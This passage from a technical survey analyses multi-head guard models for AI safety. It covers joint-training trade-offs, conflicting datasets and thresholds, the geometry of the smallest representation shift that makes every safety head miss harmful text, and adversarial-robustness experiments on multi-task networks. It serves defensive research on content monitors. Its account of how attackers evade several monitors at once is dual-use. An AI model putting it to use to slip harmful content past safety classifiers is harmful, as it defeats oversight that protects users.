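The average rose from 0.713 to 0.728, but three categories got worse. Markov and colleagues suggest that the new objective helped categories with weak results, such as self-harm and graphic violence, and hurt those with enough labelled user text, such as hate. They suspect that the encoder could not learn a representation that suited both kinds of text very well. Sexual content involving minors does not quite fit this pattern, because it improved from an already high score. The paper does not report how much scores varied between seeds, so the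 small gain for self-harm could be noise.

When the developers had only public text to train on, the same objective improved scores in all eight categories, and the self-harm score rose from 0.063 to 0.281. The effect on each head therefore depended on what data the model already had. The experiment did not include models trained on one category at a time, so it cannot show whether any of the eight heads would have done better if trained alone.

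In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in a newer guard model, the smallest Qwen3Guard, which has 0.6 billion parameters. They gave it a new head that classifies inputs as safe or unsafe, then trained the whole network on 1,000 safety cases written in several forms: prompts, replies, conversations and records of one or more AI agents at work. F1 rose from 9.8 to 66.4 on a benchmark of agent records. On eight tests with ordinary prompts and replies, F1 fell in six and rose in two, for an average loss of 0.35 points.

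This was a very good trade-off, but it involved different kinds of input to one safety head, so it is little evidence about how several heads compete. Pham and colleagues also retrained the model five times, leaving out one form of input each time. Every omission lowered the scores on all three of their benchmarks for agents and custom policies, so none of the forms seems to have harmed performance there. They did not repeat the tests on ordinary prompts and replies, where harm would be more likely. Leaving out the single-agent records also removed 47% of the training examples, so that test changed both the amount and the kind of data.

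UniGuard's tests of its training objectives are more relevant to joint training. Besides the usual classification loss, UniGuard has a contrastive loss, which gives different versions of the same case similar representations, and a calibration loss, which corrects confidence that is too high or too low. Adding the calibration loss lowered average F1 on the three benchmarks by 7.5 points without the contrastive loss, but by only 0.5 points with it. A developer who tested the calibration loss only without the contrastive loss would have wrongly concluded that it was too harmful to use. A developer who tests a safety head with only one other head could make the same mistake.

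### Combining datasets that disagree

Joint training usually means pooling datasets whose labels follow different policies. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter guard model that handles these differences by turning every label into the answer to a yes-or-no question. The model takes the text, a question such as "Does this content promote violence?" and an instruction about how strict to be, and gives a score for "yes".

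Two datasets can then label the same text differently without contradicting each other, because each pairs the text with a different question or instruction. This applies the idea of naming the task in the input to 54.1 million training examples. It also has the same drawback, since the model must process the text again for each question.

Some disagreements between datasets remained. The developers trained one version on public data and another on that data plus generated examples covering finer categories of harm. The generated data raised F1 on a test of such categories from 61.1 to 84.4 but lowered it on Aegis 2.0 from 88.5 to 87.1. That loss may be partly noise, since two ways of fine-tuning the second version differed by 0.7 points on the same test, a difference that Calvi and colleagues do not consider significant.

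They then merged the two versions with a general-purpose model by blending the weights of all three. The merged model scored 88.0 on Aegis 2.0 and 88.7 on the finer categories. It has no more parameters than either version, so a lack of capacity cannot explain most of the drop on Aegis 2.0. Training on the combined data had failed to find weights that worked well for both.

Another way to combine such datasets is to relabel them. Mo and colleagues had several language models relabel their pooled conversations using a single list of harms, and human experts settled the disputed cases. This removes many contradictions, but if a joint model learns from the new labels and the single-task models learned from the old ones, the better labels could make joint training look more effective than it is.

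### What a fair test would hold fixed

In these studies, joint training produced gains at least as often as losses, and its effects varied with the size of the encoder, the test data and the other training objectives. The results therefore do not show that adding heads generally makes each one less accurate. They also do not show that bundling is harmless, because none of the studies trained heads for, say, jailbreaks and self-harm both separately and together while controlling for other differences between the models.

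A fair test would first train every model on the same labelled texts. WildGuard's training data includes 37,976 pairs of prompts and replies that could be used for both the joint model and the single-judgment models. A second experiment that added the prompts without replies would show how much of the six-point gain came from extra text.

Comparing joint and separate models that use the same encoder isolates interference, but it gives the separate models more parameters in total. A second comparison, between one large joint model and several small separate ones, is more useful to an operator with a fixed budget. Islam and Surdeanu's figures give a rough answer for their two heads. The joint model with the large encoder takes 14.6 milliseconds per prompt, while two models with the small encoder would take about 16.6 milliseconds if run one after the other. The large joint model also scored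 higher on both judgments in all three datasets. Joint training can therefore be the better choice for a given running time, even if it causes some interference at a given encoder size.

The joint and single-head models should also get equal amounts of training and tuning. Matching the training is difficult because a joint model trained for the same number of steps as a single-head model may see fewer examples for each head. Researchers could run one comparison with equal total computation and another with equal numbers of examples per head. To match the tuning, they should try as many settings for the single-head models as for the joint one.

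Researchers can detect small losses only by repeating the training with different random seeds. On Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix, Islam and Surdeanu's scores typically had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points between seeds. At that level, a researcher would need about six runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point loss. On ToxicChat, where that standard deviation was between 1 and 2 points, six runs would reliably reveal only losses of about two points or more.

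The false-alarm rate matters most, because changing a threshold can affect F1 more than joint training does. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which operators can count as either safe or unsafe. With the same weights, counting it as safe instead of unsafe raises the 4-billion-parameter version's F1 for prompts from 69.5 to 82.8 on ToxicChat and lowers it from 90.8 to 76.3 on the original Aegis dataset.

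Joint training can cause a similar shift by accident. The Qwen Team found that doubling the share of safe examples in the training data made a model more permissive, and pooling datasets often changes that share. Some recent guard models allow for such differences. *PGuard* (2026) sets separate thresholds for prompts and replies, and *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a model with an adjustable threshold for each of seven categories. A fair test would set each head's threshold on separate data so that every head wrongly flags the same share of harmless texts, perhaps 1%, and then compare how many harmful texts the heads miss.

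For rare harms, even a 1% false-alarm rate may be too high. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled, or about 400 in a million. A head that caught 90% of these would find 360, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it would also flag about 10,000 harmless prompts. Lowering the rate to 0.1% would reduce that to about 1,000. Checking such a low rate takes a very large test set, since even 10,000 harmless prompts would produce only about ten false alarms.

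## When one change to the representation flips every head

If an encoder gives a harmful text and a harmless text the same representation, every head gives them the same score, however well trained it is, because the score depends only on the representation. Each head therefore either flags the harmless text or misses the harmful one. Adding heads or changing the combination rule would not help, because the rule would still receive the same set of scores for both texts. Separating them would require changing the encoder or adding a second one.

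Exact matches seem to be very rare in language models. But heads can also fail together when a small shift in the representation moves a text across all their thresholds. For simple heads, a short calculation gives the length of that shift.

### Identical and nearly identical representations

The clearest examples of the exact case come from image classifiers. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, 2018) constructed images that looked completely different but produced the same 1,000 output values. The images still differed in the network's full internal state, but not in the part that determined the classification. They blame the usual cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for separating its training examples but not for recording everything that distinguishes the classes. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial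 Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that training classifiers to withstand small changes to an image can make this problem worse.

Text seems to be different. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that a decoder-only transformer, the design behind most chatbots, almost surely gives any two different texts different representations at the last token. "Almost surely" means with probability 1 over the model's random starting weights. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with matching representations. The proof assumes smooth components and exact arithmetic, and it does not cover other encoder designs.

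But two representations can differ by too little to be useful. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* that, under certain conditions, repeating a text's last token changes the final representation less and less as the text gets longer. When they gave the language model Gemma 7B a string of ones, the difference approached the limits of the model's number format at about 50 digits, and it took a longer string when the digits varied. Whether a text is harmful rarely depends on one repeated token, so this result shows only that nearly identical representations exist.

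*TIDE* (2026) found that sentences differing by a single token, especially a number, can have nearly identical representations. It also proves that a later feed-forward layer, however wide, cannot separate such a pair without destabilising the model's behaviour on other inputs.

Similarity between the representations of a harmful text and a harmless one limits how robust any set of heads can be, whatever the shape of the heads. If the two representations are a distance δ apart, a shift of length δ turns the harmful text's representation into the harmless one's, so it flips every head that had classified both texts correctly.

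### The distance to one boundary

Heads that compute a weighted sum, like those in the running example, are called linear. The representations that put the sum exactly at a head's threshold form a flat boundary. The earlier margins were differences between scores, but here the useful margin is the straight-line distance from a representation to the boundary. This distance equals the difference between the sum and its value at the threshold, divided by the Euclidean length of the weight vector.

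In the rule-breaking doctor example, the prompt-harm head's sum was 2.3. Its threshold of 0.50 corresponds to a sum of 0, and its weights (1.2, 0.3, −0.2) have a length of 1.25, so its margin is 1.84. The self-harm head's sum was 2.0. Its threshold of 0.30 corresponds to a sum of −0.85, and its weights have a length of 1.19, so its margin is 2.40.

Scaling a head's weights to length 1 simplifies the calculation without moving the boundary. A head with margin m then flips when the representation moves a distance m straight towards the head's boundary. A shift in any other direction has to be longer to flip it.

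That shift also affects each other head, by an amount that depends on the cosine ρ between that head's weights and those of the target head. The cosine of two unit-length lists is their dot product, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A shift of length m aimed at one head lowers another head's sum by ρm. The two heads in the example have a cosine of 0.15, so the shift of 2.40 that flips the self-harm head lowers the prompt-harm head's sum by only 0.35, which is much less than its margin of 1.84.

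### Flipping K heads at once

Suppose K unit-length heads all flag a text, each with margin m, and every pair has cosine ρ. Call their weights w1 to wK and the sum of these lists S. The dot product of each list with itself is 1, and there are K(K − 1) ordered pairs of different lists with a dot product of ρ, so

|S|² = K + K(K − 1)ρ = K(1 + (K − 1)ρ).

The dot product of S with any one head's weights is 1 + (K − 1)ρ. A shift of length L directly opposite to S therefore lowers every head's sum by

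L(1 + (K − 1)ρ) / |S| = L√((1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K).

All the heads reach their boundaries when this equals m, which gives

L = m√(K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)).

No shorter shift will work. To flip every head, a shift must lower each sum by at least m, and so lower their total by at least Km. A shift of length L can lower the total by at most L|S|, so L must be at least Km/|S|, the same length as before.

The table gives the shortest shift as a multiple of m.

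| Heads that flag the text | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.67 | 1.29 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 2.04 | 1.38 | 1.05 |
| Limit as heads are added | none | 2.24 | 1.41 | 1.05 |

With five heads, the shortest shift is 2.24m at ρ = 0, 1.29m at ρ = 0.5 and 1.04m at ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 0.9, five heads give an operator barely more protection than one.

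The limit in the last row comes from dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by K, which gives 1/(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K). This stays below 1/ρ for any ρ between 0 and 1, so the shift never needs to be longer than m/√ρ, however many heads the developer adds. The length grows without limit only at ρ = 0, and even then doubling the length takes four times as many heads.

The cosine matters for accidental changes too. If shifts are normally distributed and equally likely in every direction, the resulting changes in two heads' sums have a correlation of ρ. If such shifts flip each head 10% of the time, they would flip both about 1% of the time at ρ = 0, 3% at ρ = 0.5 and 7% at ρ = 0.9.

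Real edits favour some directions over others. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that in 12 language models, the main direction in which harmless prompts vary averaged 82° from the direction that indicates harm. At that angle, moving a given distance along the first direction changes the position along the second by only about 14% of that distance.

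### Unequal margins

The same argument works for unequal margins if each head gets its own multiplier. The shortest shift that flips every head has a length equal to the largest possible value of

(a1m1 + … + aKmK) / |a1w1 + … + aKwK|,

where the multipliers a1 to aK can be any numbers that are zero or more, as long as at least one is above zero. Equal margins and cosines make the best multipliers equal, which gives the earlier formula.

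For two heads, the length is usually

√((m1² + m2² − 2ρm1m2) / (1 − ρ²)).

The exception is when one margin is no more than ρ times the other. The shortest change that flips the head with the larger margin then flips the other head too, and its length equals the larger margin.

In the running example, the shortest shift that flips both the prompt-harm and self-harm heads has length 2.83, which is 18% longer than the 2.40 needed to flip the self-harm head alone. A second head can add little protection even when the two are almost at right angles, because the larger margin accounts for most of the distance. When no cosine between heads is negative, the length of the shortest shift that flips every head lies between the largest margin and the square root of the sum of the squared margins.

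*Characterizing the Evasion Attackability of Multi-label Classifiers* (Yang, Han and Zhang, 2020) describes a more general version of this problem, in which an attacker wants to flip as many labels as possible with a change of limited size. Finding the best set of labels to flip is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

If a rule blocks a text when any head flags it, an attacker must flip every head that flags the text. Under a majority rule, the attacker can choose which heads to flip. For example, if all five heads of a model flag a text with equal margins m and pairwise cosines of 0.5, flipping any three is enough, and the smallest shift needed falls from 1.29m for all five heads to 1.22m for three.

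### Which heads count

K is the number of heads that would have flagged the text. For the doctor prompt, K is 2 because only the prompt-harm and self-harm heads flag it.

With specialised heads, K is often 1. A shift of length m is then enough to get a spam message past the spam head, however many other heads the model has. In this case there was no backup for the shared encoder to remove.

Datasets with many labels suggest that K will usually be much smaller than the number of heads. *Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification* (Yang, Han and Zhang, 2021) used one dataset of apps and two of images, each with 16 to 20 possible labels. Items had 1.4 to 2.9 labels on average, depending on the dataset. Safety heads could overlap more if several of them detect harm in general.

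### How closely harm directions align

The cosines between heads in commercial guard models are not public, but researchers have measured related directions inside general-purpose language models. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 linear classifiers on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, each for one kind of harm, such as employment scams or racial hate. In every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation among the 55 weight vectors.

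If the lists had equal lengths and equal cosines, that figure would imply a ρ of about 0.95. If the margins were also equal, the shortest shift that flips all 55 heads would be only 2.6% longer than the shortest shift that flips one.

The real alignment is probably lower. Shah and colleagues used ten prompts for each harm and compared them all with the same ten harmless prompts from a different dataset, so the classifiers may have learned to tell the datasets apart by style. Their average accuracy fell from 0.90 on the original data to 0.65 on other datasets. The classifiers for weapons and data theft, taken from different layers, also gave high scores to many of the same words, including "Halifax" and "Fairfield".

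Shah and colleagues also removed each classifier's direction from the model's internal representation and trained a new classifier on what remained. Average accuracy fell from about 0.90 to 0.87. If that result is reliable, a developer could train a second head at right angles to the first with little loss of accuracy. If both heads had margin m, flipping both would take a shift of 1.41m.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* reports a similar test on 12 models, in which the information about harm was instead concentrated along the first direction. This result probably deserves more weight, because Shah and colleagues had ten prompts for each harm and used 10% for testing, which is one prompt per harm.

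Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) provide better measurements of different harms in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. For each category of harm, they averaged Gemma 2 9B's activations over 32 prompts it should refuse and over 32 harmless prompts, and took the difference between the two averages as the category's direction. The table shows the cosines between the directions for four categories from one benchmark.

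| | Crime | Inappropriate topics | Unqualified advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Crime | | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Inappropriate topics | | | 0.73 |

Repeating the measurement within a category with different prompts gave average cosines of 0.98 to 0.99, so the differences between categories are not just sampling noise. But these differences provide little protection, because four heads with these directions and equal margins m would all flip after a shift of about 1.09m.

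Joad and colleagues emphasise how distinct the directions are, reporting typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 across all 11 of their categories. But several of those categories, such as requests that leave out necessary information, are not harms, so the lower figures are weak evidence about a set of safety heads.

Using the same harmless prompts for every category raises the cosines. If the averages for two harms and for the harmless prompts were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. The directions from the harmless average to the two harm averages would then have a cosine of 0.5, even if the harms had nothing special in common. A researcher studying how models represent harm would want to correct for this effect, but it matters to an operator because heads that learn from the same harmless texts could become aligned for the same reason.

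Two heads may behave alike even if the cosine between their directions is low. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.25 in Gemma 2 9B between the directions for refusing harmful requests and for refusing questions about the model itself, but cautions that this does not establish independence. When Joad and colleagues added any one of their 11 directions to the model's internal numbers at high strength, it refused at least 98% of harmful prompts and 88% of harmless ones, because later layers turned quite different shifts into the same behaviour. If heads share inner layers of their own, those layers could do the same.

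None of these directions comes from the heads of a jointly trained guard model. Joint training might align the heads more closely or separate them, and a developer could check by computing the cosines from the heads' weights.

### The cost of pushing heads apart

A developer could also penalise alignment during training. Yang and colleagues (2021) tried this on a linear classifier for 966 "creepware" apps, which people use to spy on or harass others. The strongest penalty reduced the average absolute cosine between labels from 0.23 to 0.12. These averages appear to include each label's cosine of 1 with itself. Without those, they would be about 0.18 and 0.06.

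F1 on inputs altered by an attacker rose from 0.34 to 0.53, while F1 on ordinary inputs fell from 0.76 to 0.70. When all labels were weighted equally, regardless of how common they were, F1 on ordinary inputs fell from 0.66 to 0.46. F1 therefore seems to have fallen most on rare labels, which would be a serious drawback for a judgment such as self-harm. A classifier can use one label to help predict another that often occurs with it, and the penalty suppresses some of that information.

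Lower alignment probably explains only part of the gain. Another penalty, which treated each label separately and made it less sensitive to changes, raised F1 on altered inputs to 0.44.

### From shifts to texts

The formulas assume linear heads that share the same representation. A nonlinear head has a curved boundary, so its weights don't give one fixed direction. For small shifts, its gradient with respect to the representation can be used instead. Yang and colleagues use gradients this way to estimate how easily one change could flip several labels. They divide each label's gradient by its score so that labels close to their thresholds count for more. The estimate becomes less reliable as the shift gets larger.

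Heads may also use representations from different tokens, as Qwen3Guard's prompt and reply heads do. If the two representations could move independently, one could join them into a longer list in which each head has zero weights for the other's numbers. The cosine between the heads' weights would then be 0, and flipping both heads, each with margin m, would require a combined shift of 1.41m.

In practice, the representations do not move independently, because the model computes both from the same conversation. The same caution applies to the cosine of just 0.16 that *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found between a harm direction measured at the user's instruction and a refusal direction measured later. It also applies to heads at different depths, even though *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) found cosines of only 0.14 to 0.38 between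 early and late self-harm directions.

The most important limit is that a user can change only the text, so some shifts may be impossible to produce. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved that adding a vector to a model's activations almost surely produces a result that no prompt matches exactly. This is because there are only countably many possible prompts, so their representations can't fill a continuous space.

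This is less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker does not need an exact match. Harmful text will get through if its representation lies anywhere in the region on the harmless side of every head's boundary. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close real prompts can come to a shifted representation.

With linear heads, a text's representation must therefore be at least L from the original to make every head miss. A text at that distance might not exist, or it might no longer be harmful. Distances from different encoders also aren't directly comparable, because multiplying an encoder's outputs by ten and dividing its heads' weights by ten changes the distances but not the scores.

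Monitors with separate encoders can still fail together. A rewording shifts the text's representation in every encoder, and if each shift crosses the corresponding monitor's boundary, all the monitors miss the text. This could happen often if the encoders learned similar features from similar data. But with separate encoders, each head is directly affected only by the shift in its own encoder, whereas in a shared encoder the same shift affects every head.

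## What experiments on multi-task networks found about robustness

The geometry of linear heads gives the length of the shift that would flip them all, but not how easily an attacker can produce it. Joint training changes the encoder, which could make that shift harder or easier to produce. Researchers have tested this mostly on image networks, and their results conflict. In a typical experiment, a program with full access to a network makes small changes to an image, within a fixed limit, to increase the network's errors as much as possible. The attack can target one head or all of them at once. A network is robust if it keeps giving the right answers under attack.

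### A theorem about the average loss

Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, argued that networks with more tasks are harder to attack. They measure a network's vulnerability by the largest change in its loss that a perturbation of a given size can cause, averaged over a dataset. For tiny perturbations, this is proportional to the length of the loss's gradient with respect to the input, which lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. (The gradients in joint training were with respect to the encoder's parameters.)

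Suppose a joint attack targets the average loss of M tasks with gradients r1 to rM. The gradient of that average is R = (r1 + … + rM)/M. If each gradient has an average squared length of σ² and each pair has correlation ρ, adding up the dot products as for linear heads gives

average |R|² = σ²(1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M,

so vulnerability is proportional to

√((1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M).

For four uncorrelated tasks the factor is 0.5, half the vulnerability of a single task. For four tasks with ρ = 0.5 it is 0.79, and adding more tasks never lowers it below about 0.71.

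This factor is the reciprocal of the one for flipping K linear heads at once. Both come from adding gradients or weights that partly cancel. If the cancellation makes a movement half as effective, the attacker has to move twice as far.

The proof assumes tiny perturbations measured by Euclidean length, equally weighted losses, and gradients that all follow the same distribution with an average of zero. Mao and colleagues justify the zero average by saying that the model has converged, but convergence brings the average gradient with respect to the parameters to zero, not necessarily the average gradient with respect to the input. This error matters little because the calculation also works with average dot products in place of correlations. The assumption that the gradients have similar lengths matters more, and it often fails.

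The theorem also covers only the average loss, so an important head may still fail easily. Suppose four heads have uncorrelated gradients of length 1 and the attacker can make a perturbation of length 0.1. A joint attack raises the average loss by 0.05. An attack on the self-harm head alone raises that head's loss by 0.1, as much as if the other heads did not exist, but raises the average by only 0.025. An operator who measured only the average would therefore rate the self-harm attack as milder than the joint attack, even though it is more dangerous.

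### The 2020 experiments

Mao and colleagues tested their idea on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, and Taskonomy, a set of indoor scenes. The 11 Taskonomy tasks include segmentation (labelling each pixel by object type) and depth estimation. The joint gradient generally became shorter as they trained networks on more tasks, up to six at once. Depth estimation was an exception, which they attribute to the wide range of its outputs.

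On Cityscapes, the segmentation score measured how well the predicted regions overlapped the true ones, with 100 as a perfect match. A network trained only on segmentation scored 44.8 without an attack and 15.8 under a joint attack. A network trained on three tasks scored 45.8 without an attack and 16.4 under a joint attack. The comparison gives the three-task network an advantage, because its attacker had to spread the same perturbation over three tasks.

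Single-task attacks are a better test of whether joint training improves the encoder, since the attacker can ignore the other heads. In one such test, the segmentation-only network's score fell from 48.6 to 10.2, and the best joint network's score fell from 49.6 to 11.2. Joint training helped a little, but both networks lost more than three-quarters of their score.

The Taskonomy results look stronger. The researchers paired each of the 11 tasks with each of the others, which gave 110 networks, and attacked the main task in each. Under attack, 90 of them did better than a network trained on the main task alone, and the average improvement across all pairs was 10%. The effect depended heavily on the second task, with the error in depth estimation under attack falling by 59% when that task was segmentation but rising by 6% when it was 3D edge detection.

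However, Mao and colleagues tried two weights for each partner task and kept whichever gave the more robust network. Even if joint training had no effect and scores varied only by chance, the better of two networks would beat a single-task network about two thirds of the time, or about 73 of the 110 pairs. The actual count of 90 is still evidence of a benefit, but weaker than it seems.

### The 2022 challenge

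Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, trained networks on 935 combinations of 11 tasks. The robustness benefit of multi-task training held when they limited perturbations by the l2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change. It did not hold reliably under the l∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value, or for larger perturbations.

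The difference between the results for the two norms may come from the size of the attacks. The paper's description suggests that both kinds of attack had the same limit, 8/255. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, and changing every one by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 14, or roughly 440 times the l2 limit. The l2 attacks would then have been far weaker, and the theorem is most accurate for weak attacks.

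The choice of norm cannot explain the whole disagreement, because Mao and colleagues also used l∞ limits in their experiments. But in the Taskonomy pairs, their limit was half as large, and they gave the partner task a weight of only 0.1 or 0.01, while Ghamizi and colleagues weighted all tasks equally. A partner task with a low weight might stabilize the encoder without interfering much with the main task.

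Joint training reduced robustness more often in larger networks. With the two larger versions of ResNet, a standard image encoder, 80% of the joint networks were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts when the attack targeted one task. With the smallest version, among 20 pairings of five tasks, the second task reduced the main task's vulnerability in 11 and increased it in 9. In Islam and Surdeanu's guard model, by contrast, the larger encoder gained ordinary accuracy from joint training. A developer therefore cannot assume that an encoder large enough to avoid interference will also be robust.

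### Marginal vulnerability

Ghamizi and colleagues argue that the number of tasks matters less than how vulnerable each one is. They define a task's marginal vulnerability as the change in the network's vulnerability when an attack also targets that task.

Suppose a network has one task with a gradient of length 1. Adding an uncorrelated task with a gradient of the same length lowers the joint vulnerability from 1 to √2/2, or about 0.71, as the 2020 theorem predicts. If the new gradient instead has length 4, the joint vulnerability rises to √17/2, or about 2.06. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes all gradients have similar lengths.

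If the joint loss is the average of the task losses, adding a task to N others makes the joint gradient N/(N + 1) times the old one plus 1/(N + 1) times the new task's gradient. The length of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the lengths, so the joint vulnerability can rise only if the new task alone is more vulnerable than the existing set is as a whole. This assumes tiny perturbations and an unchanged encoder.

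To test the idea, Ghamizi and colleagues trained networks on five tasks and then attacked them, adding one task to the attack at a time. Vulnerability often rose, mainly when segmentation was added. Part of this rise may reflect differences in loss scale, because segmentation used a different kind of loss from the other tasks. Multiplying a loss by ten makes its gradient ten times as large without changing the network's predictions. Safety heads usually all use cross-entropy loss, which makes their vulnerabilities easier to compare.

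### Stronger attacks and false robustness

If vulnerable tasks dominate the joint loss, giving them less weight in training should make the model more robust. Ghamizi and colleagues tried this with weights that earlier researchers had chosen for accuracy, and vulnerability to a standard attack fell for every pair of tasks. For depth estimation paired with surface direction, the error that the attack added fell from 6.9 to 1.7 times the error on unaltered images.

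They then used two adaptive attacks, which adjust to the network as they run. One changes its step size, and the other rebalances the tasks so that it attacks all of them. Against these attacks, the reweighted networks were about as vulnerable as the originals. Reweighting had caused gradient masking, which means the gradient became a poor guide for the standard attack, but the harmful perturbations still existed and a better search could find them.

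Weak attacks can also lead to the wrong conclusion about how adding tasks affects robustness. The table shows the results for a network trained with equal weights to detect the edges where one object hides another. The last column gives the higher figure from the two adaptive attacks, since a network is no more robust than the strongest attack on it shows.

| Trained together with | Standard attack | Stronger adaptive attack |
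|---|---|---|
| No other task | 22.6 | 90.2 |
| Segmentation | 12.9 | 135.4 |
| Depth | 19.3 | 171.8 |
| Straight-line distance | 18.4 | 159.7 |
| Surface direction | 15.2 | 138.8 |

Every partner task seems to make edge detection more robust under the standard attack but makes it more vulnerable under the stronger attacks. Edge detection is the most extreme case in the study, and all four partners helped the surface-direction task even under the stronger attacks. The reversal still casts doubt on the 90 successes out of 110, which Mao and colleagues measured with a standard attack.

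Joint attacks have a similar weakness. *Attacking All Tasks at Once Using Adversarial Examples in Multi-Task Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that an attack on the sum of the losses is driven mostly by the task with the largest gradient and does relatively little harm to the others. Both earlier studies used attacks of this kind, so the robustness they reported could have come from a poorly balanced attack rather than from the network. A better balanced attack was up to 80% more effective.

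Zhang, Liu and colleagues also compared networks that split into separate branches at different depths. Networks that shared more parameters were generally more vulnerable, because a perturbation aimed at one task carried over more easily to related ones. Zhang, Liu and colleagues write that the 2022 study overturned the 2020 conclusion, but this is too strong, since Ghamizi and colleagues say only that they "tone down" the earlier claim.

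Perturbations can carry over from one network to another even when the two share no trained parameters. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, attacked separate networks for driving images. Some only detected objects, and others also traced their outlines. A perturbation aimed at one detector cut the score of an outlining network with the same type of encoder from 19.8 to 1.5. The score of an outlining network with a very different encoder fell from 21.0 to 9.4.

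The attacked networks still tended to make different mistakes, so Chen and colleagues could detect most attacks by checking whether the outputs matched. This defence would probably work less well for safety heads. Two image networks can disagree about the position, type and number of many objects, but if every safety head wrongly answers "safe", the outputs match and the check misses the attack.

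### Choosing an extra task

Some of the same researchers later found a more dependable way to benefit from extra tasks. *GAT* (Ghamizi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines them with adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that an attack has altered. The method, called guided adversarial training, adds a second head during training, adjusts the loss weights at each step and penalises certain differences between the tasks' gradients. It removes the extra head after training.

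The table shows the accuracy of a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. AutoAttack is a standard combination of several strong attacks.

| Extra task in training | Unaltered images | Standard attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 39.1% | 27.0% |
| Animal or vehicle | 73.7% | 48.4% | 32.5% |
| Angle of rotation | 56.5% | 36.1% | 13.8% |
| Order of scrambled pieces | 44.0% | 33.0% | 29.6% |

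The animal-or-vehicle task helped against both attacks, while learning the angle of rotation halved accuracy under AutoAttack. The 29.6% for scrambled pieces is doubtful, because one of the attacks in AutoAttack reduced that network's accuracy to 23.0% by itself, and the full set should have reduced it at least as much.

The weights mattered as much as the choice of task. With equal weights, adding the animal-or-vehicle task lowered accuracy under the standard attack from 39.1% to 32.2%. So reweighting helped here after failing in 2022, though these networks had also trained on altered images.

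It is hard to tell in advance which task will help. On chest X-rays, learning the patient's gender made detection of a lung condition much more robust, while learning the patient's age made it worse. Trials on a small network may be a useful guide. In the 2022 study, the vulnerability of task combinations on the smallest ResNet correlated at 0.94 with their vulnerability on a larger one.

The animal-or-vehicle task is the closest to a safety judgment, because its label is a coarser version of the main one, much as "harmful" is a coarser version of "self-harm". When a network was trained only on images altered to fool this extra head, its main head still reached 42.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 12.2% for the rotation task. Closely related heads therefore seem to share weaknesses, so training one to resist attacks can protect another. The same overlap may help an attacker fool both,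 but GAT cannot test this because it keeps only the main head.

### A weak head in the final decision

*Hear No Evil* (Das and Chau, 2022) tests speech recognition models in which several heads stay in use. Each model has an encoder trained with two heads that both transcribe speech, a decoder and a simpler head known as CTC. Some versions also have a head that identifies the speaker's accent. The attacker adds faint noise to a recording to make the system transcribe a text the attacker has chosen. The table shows how far the output was from that text after the longest attack, so a higher figure means a more robust system.

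| Heads in training | Heads in use | Word error rate against the attacker's text |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder | Decoder | 49.8 |
| CTC | CTC | 7.1 |
| Both | Both | 20.4 |
| Both | Decoder | 63.3 |
| Both and accent | Decoder | 67.0 |

Training with the CTC head made the decoder more robust, but using the CTC head in the final decision more than cancelled the gain. The system added the two heads' scores, so the attacker could push the CTC score high enough to outweigh the decoder's. Even the best system was less robust to longer attacks. Its figure fell from 100.7 after 500 steps to 67.0 after 2,000, and more steps would probably have lowered it further.

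A guard model that averages its heads' scores would have the same problem, since a very low score from a weak head could cancel a strong head's flag. If the model instead blocks content when any head flags it, a weak head can't cancel another head's flag, but an attacker who wants the system to block harmless content needs to fool only the weakest head. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) shows that small changes to an image can make guard models raise such false alarms.

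### From images to safety heads

No published experiment appears to have compared how well jointly trained safety heads and the same heads trained separately withstand attack. The closest work from 2025 and 2026 addresses other questions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares ten finished guard models, which cannot isolate the effect of joint training. In two of the model families, the smaller version was more robust than the larger one. *Multi-task Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Model with Few-shot Queries* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that text altered to attack one language task can also work against another, even when the attacker cannot see inside the model. Even for images, *RobuMTL* (2026) describes the robustness of multi-task networks as "underexplored".

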